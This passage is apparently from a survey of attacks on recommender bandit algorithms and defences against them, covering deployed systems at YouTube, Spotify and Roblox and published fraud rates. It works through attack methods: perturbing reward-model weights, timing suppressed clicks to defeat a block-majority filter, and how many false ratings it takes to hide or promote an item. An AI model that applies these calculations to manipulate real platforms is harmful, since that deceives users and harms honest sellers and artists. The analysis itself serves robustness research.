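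UCB makes no random choices, so with the images in hand the attacker can calculate the entire run. Suppose the reward model is linear and scores an image with features $X$ as $w^\top X$. After a change of $\delta$ to the weights, arm $a$ beats arm $b$ in round $t$ if

$$(w+\delta)^\top(\bar X_a-\bar X_b)>\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_b}}-\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of an arm's images so far and $N$ is their number. The condition is linear in $\delta$. The attacker writes down one condition for each comparison it wants to win and finds the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies them all, which is a standard optimisation problem.

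An attacker needs 8,910 conditions to dictate every choice among 10 arms over 1,000 rounds, but only 990 to keep the learner away from the best arm. A faster method goes through the run round by round and adds a condition only when the learner is about to pick the best arm. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the number of conditions grew roughly like $\log T$ with this method.

The attack gets easier as the number of features $d$ grows. Suppose the average images of two arms differ by 0.1 in every feature, and the attacker wants to move their scores 0.2 apart. The attacker has to change each weight by 0.02 with 100 features, but only by 0.0002 with 10,000, because the small changes add up across features. The total length of the change falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the attacker can control the whole run once $d$ is at least $KT$, the number of arms times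 the number of rounds, and that the length of the required change then shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt d$.

For neural reward models, they use the same linear approximation that NeuralUCB's theory relies on. They attack two public models, one that rates how attractive an image is and one that checks whether an image's composition matches a description. They report success rates close to 100% for their targeted changes, while random changes to the weights had little effect. Their defence lowers the success rate only under certain conditions.

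These tests used UCB and two other simple bandits, and the task wasn't recommendation. But a recommender that learns from predicted satisfaction instead of clicks would have the same weak point. Uncertainty weights would offer little protection, because the altered prediction model biases every score.

### Timing false clicks on a ranked list

The click filter of Ghaffari and colleagues shows how much an adaptive attacker could gain on ranked lists. The filter takes a majority vote within each block of an item's feedback. If a block has nine users and 60% of users would click, 73% of blocks have a majority of clicks when all feedback is honest.

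A rule that inverts each response with probability 20% changes 1.8 responses per block on average and lowers this share only to 64%. An attacker that knows where the blocks begin can let the first four clicks in each block through and suppress the rest. This takes only 1.5 changes per block on average, but leaves no block with a majority of clicks, so the filter scores the item as one that users don't want at all. A service could make this attack harder by keeping the blocks secret or by drawing them at random after the responses are collected.

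### A reward attack aimed at the weights

An adaptive attack on rewards would test uncertainty weights most directly, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Telikani and Gandomi ran one against R-NeuralUCB.

The film example illustrates what such an attack could do to CW-OFUL, the linear learner whose weighting R-NeuralUCB uses. Suppose each film has its own feature, the exploration constant $\beta$ is 1 and the weight threshold is 0.2. The attacker waits until the learner shows the drama and then replaces the rating of 0.8 with 0.

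| Learner | False zeros needed to hide the drama for good | Total corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, $\beta=1$ | 2 | 1.6 |
| CW-OFUL, $\beta=1$ | 7 | 5.6 |
| CW-OFUL, $\beta$ raised to allow for 5.6 units | about 26 | about 21 |

With the weights, the attacker needs 3.5 times as large a budget, but seven false ratings are still enough. The attacker makes the last one in about round 870, and the learner then shows the comedy for the rest of the run. This causes nearly 2,000 in regret for viewers over 10,000 rounds. With the larger $\beta$ that CW-OFUL's theorem requires (third row), an attacker with a budget of 5.6 units runs out before it can make the learner stop showing the drama.

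For the neural version, the outcome can't be worked out by hand, because false ratings also affect the later weights. A fair experiment would run the same attacker with the same attack budget against NeuralUCB, NeuralUCB-WGD and R-NeuralUCB, keep the false ratings within the normal range and include a run without an attack. AdvBandit's imitation of the learner already estimates how uncertain the learner is about each item, so a reward attacker could use it to delay changing a film's ratings until the learner is confident about the film and its ratings count in full.

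## Evidence from recommenders in use

The attacks described so far were studied through proofs, simulations or stored data. Several companies have published papers about bandits that serve real users. These bandits update less often than the ones in the tests and often choose from changing catalogues, which affects how well the known attacks would work.

### From replayed clicks to live tests

Li and colleagues reported a 12.5% gain for LinUCB at Yahoo, which they measured by replaying logged visits. In May 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors randomly chosen articles and logged their clicks. The researchers then ran LinUCB through this log and kept an event only if LinUCB chose the article the visitor had seen. With 20 candidate articles, they kept about one event in 20. This method gives an unbiased estimate of clicks, but it cannot test LinUCB against an adaptive attacker, because nobody who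 clicked in 2009 could react to LinUCB's choices.

Later systems learned from live traffic. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of LinUCB that explores about a million recently uploaded YouTube videos. Exploration uses at most 2% of traffic, and the best videos it finds become candidates for everyone else. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) tested a neural bandit for six weeks on 0.3% of the traffic of a large short-video service. The bandit calculates uncertainty from the network's last layer and ranks videos by random draws, as in Thompson sampling.

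Since March 2025, a neural bandit has helped arrange Spotify's home page by choosing each user's mix of music and podcasts (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, 2025). It has no exploration bonus but draws a mix at random in 1.5% of cases, and the paper leaves UCB for future work. Spotify's podcast recommender, described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), went into production after a two-month test in which it did no deliberate exploration.

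Three papers report live tests of simpler learners. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes using LinUCB to arrange recommendation modules on Target's product pages. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reports a test of a bandit that picks thumbnails for games on Roblox. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers push messages on a large consumer marketplace.

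| Service | Learner | Arms | Exploration | When feedback takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Linear UCB | About a million new videos | At most 2% of traffic | After 45 minutes (median) |
| Short-video service | Neural, last layer | Hundreds to thousands of videos per request | Random draws | After the next training run |
| Spotify home page | Neural | Mixes of music and podcasts | 1.5% random | After training on two weeks of logs |
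| Roblox | Thompson sampling | Thumbnails | Random draws | Often after 2 to 8 hours |
| Target | LinUCB | 18 page modules | Bonus | After daily training |
| Marketplace | LinUCB | Five messages | Bonus plus 10% random | After a delay |

None of these systems uses NeuralUCB's full-gradient bonus. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) compared NeuralUCB with Neural Thompson Sampling for a tool that makes suggestions to sales representatives. The two algorithms earned similar rewards in offline tests, and the tool uses Thompson sampling.

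Speed is one obstacle to using R-NeuralUCB. Target's service answers 95% of requests in under 25 milliseconds, while R-NeuralUCB took roughly a second per recommendation in tests by Qi and colleagues.

### How delay changes an attack

Three false zeros removed the drama in the first section's example because the learner updated after every rating. If it instead updates once a day and shows the drama 1,000 times on the first day, three false zeros lower the drama's average only from 0.80 to 0.798, and the attacker needs more than 250 to push it below the comedy's 0.60. With batched updates, an attacker therefore has to falsify a substantial share of a film's ratings.

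Hidden items can also come back. Rath and colleagues retrain LinUCB every day on a window of recent days. Once the false ratings leave the window, the drama in the film example has no ratings left, so its score rises to 1.00 and the learner shows it again. Random exploration has a similar effect. With its 10% floor, the marketplace shows each of its five messages in at least 2% of rounds, or 20,000 in a million. If a learner had to show the drama that often and learned from every showing, the attack by Jun and colleagues would have to change the ratings by a total of 12,000 instead of at most 75.

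However, delay helps an attacker who wants to promote an item. Suppose ten fake accounts each give the western a rating of 1. If we ignore exploration bonuses, a learner that updates at once needs only 14 honest ratings of 0.3 to bring the western's average back below the comedy's 0.60. A service that updates every few hours may show the western thousands of times before it processes those honest ratings.

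Zhao and Zhao designed their method to stop Roblox from showing weak new thumbnails too often, but it also limits the effect of early false feedback. In their live test, a new thumbnail starts with a tenth as many imaginary past results as the leading thumbnail has on record. If the leader has 100,000 results, the newcomer starts with 10,000, and 100 false failures lower its estimated success rate by only a hundredth of its value. With the usual starting point of one success and one failure, the same failures would lower the estimate from 50% to 1%. The method also slows learning from honest feedback.

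### Filtering feedback before the learner sees it

Hejazinia, Eastman and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit*, describe a non-contextual bandit that divides visitors to the holiday-rental site Vrbo among several recommendation algorithms. They warn that web crawlers and scrapers might skew this division. The system counts visitors instead of visits and updates once a night, but they point out that averaging removes only unbiased noise. They rely on a separate bot-detection service for bots that push the results in one direction.

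YouTube's filters, as Yi and colleagues describe them, check whether a video is safe and good enough to recommend, but not whether the feedback on it is genuine.

Checking feedback for fraud takes time, and delays harm the performance of a learner that depends on fresh data. When Yi and colleagues deliberately delayed YouTube's updates by an extra 20 minutes, total rewards on explored videos fell by 12%. An extra 40 minutes lowered them by 23%. A service that held back new feedback for a fraud check could expect a similar loss, but one that updates nightly already has hours to run the check.

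Some corrections for bias in honest feedback increase the influence of fake clicks. Customers see modules at the bottom of a page less often, so Rath and colleagues give clicks there more weight, up to a limit. If customers see the seventh position a quarter as often as the first, a click there can count four times as much, even if it comes from a bot that scrolled down to make it.

### How much feedback is fake

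Review sites and streaming services publish figures on the fraud they detect. Tripadvisor found that 2.7 million of the 31.1 million reviews submitted in 2024, just under 9%, were fake (NBC DFW, *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*). Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews that year (TechInformed, *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*), about 7% of the 61 million that users posted (SalesTechStar, *Trustpilot Trust Report*). On the music service Deezer, 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess (*Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry*, 2026).

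These similar percentages don't confirm each other, because the companies count different things and define fraud differently. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022, but its detection also improved, so fraud itself may have grown much less.

Detected fraud differs from the false feedback that reaches a recommender, because a service may remove the fakes it detects before the learner trains on them and can't count the fakes it misses. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else. That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove any particular review was fake.

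A fraud check may serve a purpose other than protecting a recommender. Deezer states in a regulatory filing that it excludes detected fake streams from royalty payments (Deezer, 2025), but that alone doesn't remove them from the data that trains a recommender.

### From a fraud rate to a corruption level

Converting Deezer's 8% into a corruption level $C$ requires several assumptions. Suppose a bandit makes a million recommendations and receives a reward of 1 whenever the listener plays the track. Listeners, including bots, play 300,000 of the tracks. Suppose also that a genuine listener would have skipped every track a bot played, so each fake play adds 1 to $C$.

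If fraud is as common among these plays as on the whole service, the service detects 24,000 fake ones. The number that reach the learner depends on how many the service removes and how many it misses. If it detects 90% of all fraud, for example, it misses another 2,667 fake plays. Bots may also play their tracks without a recommendation, which would make fraud rarer among recommended tracks.

| Detected fraud among recommended plays | Detected plays removed before learning? | Share of all fraud detected | $C$ |
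|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | No | 100% | 24,000 |
| 8% | Yes | 90% | 2,667 |
| 0.8% | Yes | 50% | 2,400 |
| 0.8% | Yes | 90% | 267 |

When $C$ is unknown, CW-OFUL's guarantee covers corruption levels up to about $\sqrt T=1{,}000$, ignoring constants. The same published fraud rate can therefore lead to a corruption level 24 times this limit or one well below it.

A longer horizon makes the guarantee harder to meet, because a steady rate of fraud makes $C$ grow in proportion to $T$. Even at the lowest rate in the table, $C$ exceeds $\sqrt T$ after about 14 million recommendations. A service like Spotify, with more than 600 million users, could make that many recommendations within a day.

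A learner may still work when fraud exceeds the level its guarantee covers, because streaming fraud mostly aims to collect royalties rather than to do the learner the most damage. But the fraud is spread unevenly. CelebrityAccess reports that AI-generated music made up 3% of Deezer's streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. At 85%, a learner that counted every stream would record nearly seven times as many plays for this music as were genuine.

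Deezer deals with this by removing fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations. These tracks are then no longer arms of the bandit, so there is no need to sort their true rewards from false ones. However, AI-generated tracks account for at most about a third of the fraudulent streams according to the same figures, so most of the fraud involves other music.

### Documented manipulation

The documented cases mostly involve people promoting their own items. Tripadvisor (2025) reports that 54% of the fraud it detected in 2024 consisted of positive reviews from owners, employees or others connected with the reviewed business. The company also warned about 9,000 businesses for offering rewards for reviews. It says owners do this to raise their rankings, but its release doesn't measure how far the rankings moved or mention bandit algorithms.

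In theory, an attacker can steer a bandit with less falsification by lowering rivals' ratings than by raising their own. But a restaurant owner would have to attack every competitor, while promoting their own restaurant takes only one campaign. A bandit also shows an overrated restaurant often, so it collects honest ratings that would correct the fraud, whereas a restaurant hidden by false low ratings may get none.

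Music fraud has a direct financial motive. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, points out that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for other artists. Companies promote bots to musicians as a valid way to grow their brand. This account describes lost royalties and does not show that fraud affected what a bandit learned.

Mass uploading could take up many of a bandit's recommendations even without false feedback. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026. YouTube's bandit gives every eligible new video priority until it has some feedback. If a music service did the same and showed each of these tracks ten times, it would use nearly 900,000 recommendations a day on them. Deezer avoids this by excluding these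 tracks from its recommendations.

Research on robust bandits often cites fraud as a motive without documenting an attack on a bandit in use. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider, 2020) uses click farms as its motivation and proves that fake users can lead standard ranking algorithms to poor results. Lykouris and colleagues likewise give botnets as an example of what a robust learner should withstand. Hejazinia and colleagues come closer to direct evidence, because they ran a live bandit and worried about bots, but they report a risk rather than an attack.

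### No field trial found

Two searches of research preprints found no live trial of a corruption-robust bandit. News reports and company websites were not searched for such trials or for attacks on deployed bandits, so any trial or confirmed attack described only there would have been missed.

Evidence for new defences still comes from controlled experiments, and even a live trial would need careful controls. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, from September 2026, the robust learner lost 0.546% of the achievable reward on clean data with no allowance for corruption, but only 0.353% with an allowance of 240 units. A company that switched to a robust bandit and saw better results could therefore mistake a better exploration setting for protection against fraud.

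The two learners in a trial would also need separate data, or false feedback given to one would train the other. Zhao and Zhao assigned whole games to each method in the Roblox experiment for a similar reason. Clicks would be a poor measure of success because bots can produce them. Clicks and purchases can also diverge widely without any sign of fraud, as they did in Vrbo's test. The algorithm that had won an earlier bandit test raised clicks by 10.8%, but its 0.3% effect on purchases was smaller than the margin of error.

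### Why platforms' silence is weak evidence

A company whose bandit had been attacked would have reasons to keep quiet, since details could help other attackers and worry customers. It might also never notice the attack, because when an item loses recommendations after a series of bad ratings, the records look the same whether the ratings were honest or false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular service has suffered a successful attack, and a 5% chance that the company would disclose the attack if it had. If the company discloses nothing, the probability of an attack falls only to 48.7%.

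The lack of published reports about defences is slightly more informative. Companies like to publish successful live tests, so if a robust bandit had clearly improved a large service, there is a fair chance that a paper would have reported it. But companies have less reason to publish failed trials, and they may prefer to keep a working fraud defence secret.
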